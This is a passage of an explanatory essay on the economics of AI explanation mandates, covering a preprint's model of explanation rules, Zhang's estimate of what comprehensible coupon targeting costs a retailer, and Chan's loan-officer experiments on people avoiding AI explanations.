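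Distinguishing a mandate to explain from a mandate to explain fully resolves part of the conflict. The preprint's result favours a mandate set at whatever level the policy-maker thinks best. That level is full explanation when βt is below 4/9 and somewhat less when βt is above it, although the result for higher values relies on the doubtful condition. Such a mandate is never worse than an optional rule, but it is no better when βt is small. The preprint therefore supports mandates but rejects full explanation as a universal requirement, and the published version also rejects that requirement.

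The versions also use different measures of success. The policy-maker in the published version maximises consumer surplus, which counts only customers' benefits, and the case against full explanations arises when customers and firms want different amounts of explanation. But the change of goal probably can't account for the whole disagreement. In the worked example, an 80% requirement triples customers' average benefit, so they gain even more from a mandate than society does.

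The case for flexibility seems to rest on quality. Malik, one of the researchers, told Davis that customers may prefer that companies "don't explain everything, which could lead to better products". In the preprint's equations, raising both firms' explanation levels together leaves their quality unchanged as long as they compete on explanations, but unequal levels affect it. If only one firm in the example explained, its quality would rise from 10 to 13.75 and its rival's would fall to 6.25. Whether customers benefit overall depends on how many of them care about quality, and a regulator would have to find that out for each market.

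Neither result is much of a guide to credit laws. Every customer in the preprint's model buys from one of the firms, so nobody is refused, whereas US law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Customers in the model also know how good each firm's explanations are before they choose. Few borrowers could compare lenders that way, so a lender may not win any customers by explaining well.

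### What explainable targeting costs a firm

The model assumes that explaining is free. Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, estimates what a strict explanation rule would cost a firm that decides which customers get a discount. Under this rule, the firm must be able to state its whole policy in one short sentence, such as "send a coupon to people in Chicago who haven't bought anything for thirty days". The sentence must be the actual policy, not a summary of a more complex one.

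The data come from an American retailer of electronics and other durable goods. In 2003 it ran a randomised trial with 176,961 households, half of which received a $10 coupon by post before December. Zhang used about 150 facts about past purchases to predict which households would spend enough extra to justify the mailing, assuming a profit margin of 45% and a postage cost of 37 cents. Zhang trained the models on 80% of the households and tested them on the rest.

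| Who gets the coupon | Profit per customer |
|---|---|
| Everyone | $2.42 |
| People chosen by a sparse linear model (lasso) | $2.70 |
| People chosen by a causal forest | $2.78 |
| People who fit the best three-clause sentence | about $2.80 |
| People chosen by a neural network trained to maximise profit | $3.03 |

Using the sentence instead of the neural network costs the firm 23 cents per customer, or 7.5% of profit. But the sentence does about as well as the causal forest, a standard method for this task, so a firm using that method would lose almost nothing by switching. The cost of explanation depends on how good the firm's opaque model is, and it may have grown since 2003 as firms have collected more data. Zhang also shows that a firm does at least as well by searching the data for the best sentence as by simplifying a finished black-box model.

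Even the best sentence isn't easy to follow. It selects people who were in the top half of spenders at Christmas over the past two years but not in spring, or who were in the bottom half during the previous year's holiday promotion. A customer could check this against her own receipts but would hardly find it a satisfying reason.

Zhang compares the loss with the fines available under the GDPR. For a firm with 10 million customers, a loss of 23 cents per customer comes to $2.3 million a month. If the firm has a 10% chance of paying a $20 million fine, the expected fine is $2 million, so it might prefer to break the law. The comparison is rough because the loss is monthly and based on one December promotion, while the fine has no stated period.

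It also assumes a much stricter law than the one in force, since the CJEU lets companies keep a complex model if they explain the result. Offering a $10 coupon probably isn't a significant enough decision to trigger the GDPR's right. The 7.5% is better read as the cost of banning complex models for this task than as the cost of complying with EU law, which would include staff, record-keeping and legal advice.

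A loss of profit isn't necessarily a loss to society. In an interview for the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Zhang argues that opaque targeting can help customers when firms compete, because accurate models let firms offer better deals to win them over. A monopolist, however, can use the same model to charge each customer as much as they will pay. Restricting the model would then shift some of its profit to customers.

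### People who would rather not see the reasons

Firms might explain AI outputs without a law if people wanted explanations enough. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested how much people who make decisions with AI want them. Online participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and decided how to allocate real $10,000 loans. Chan's public plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), set a target of 2,500 people for the main experiment.

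Each participant considered two unemployed borrowers, one the AI rated low risk and one it rated high risk. Participants could see the AI's predictions, and many could also choose whether to see an explanation of them. According to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the research, some participants earned a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others earned $1.00 if the borrower repaid.

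The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the predictions, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the predictions, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanations.

Chan attributes this to wilful ignorance. Following the AI's advice paid best, but an explanation might reveal that the AI had marked a borrower down for being female or not white, and it is easier to follow such advice without knowing that. The evidence for this is fairly good. The difference between the two groups almost disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with arbitrary details, and it also shrank when the instructions described the explanations as purely financial. But the bonus accounts for only about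 9 points of the avoidance. Many people with nothing to gain from ignorance also skipped the explanations, perhaps to save time.

Altiorem reports that when an explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk rating, participants were 7.4 points more likely to move towards treating the two borrowers equally. Other people could pay a little to cut the bonus of someone who had followed a biased recommendation, and their penalties were 51% higher for those who had chosen not to find out about the bias.

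A second experiment removed the moral conflict and measured what people would pay for an explanation that could make their predictions more accurate. The AI had rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether that gap was the reason. They then found out, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

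Participants were then willing to pay 25.6% less for the explanation, even though the new fact should have made it more valuable. If the explanation showed that the gap was the reason for the rating, a participant would know that the AI had misread the gap and could discount the rating. The amount people were willing to pay rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided them through this reasoning. People apparently treated the new fact as a substitute for the explanation, when they needed both.

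### Leaving disclosure to the market

These results weaken the case for letting demand decide who gets an explanation. In the main experiment, the people who avoided explanations were the ones making the decisions, and the borrowers who might have been harmed had no say. The lender has little reason to step in, since overriding the AI's advice would cost it money. If a bank pays its staff by results and shows the AI's reasons only when they click a button, few may click it in cases where the reasons would be awkward.

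Willingness to pay is also a poor guide to what an explanation is worth. Chan's second experiment suggests that people underestimate how much an explanation would help them when they have information the AI lacks. A short lesson on combining their information with the AI's might help them more than a mandate.

One person's explanation can also benefit others. If a borrower learns from an explanation that a lender's model incorrectly scores people with career breaks, all of them gain when the lender fixes it. But she has no reason to count their gain when deciding whether to ask for one. Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) propose treating explanations in credit scoring as a public good, something that markets tend to undersupply because people can benefit without paying for it.

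The experiments give weaker support for requiring that staff see an explanation every time. Chan's participants were online volunteers who could earn at most a dollar, and trained loan officers whose careers are at stake might behave differently. The explanations also named race and gender. A real explanation would more likely name a proxy, such as time in the current job, and a loan officer could read it without noticing any bias.
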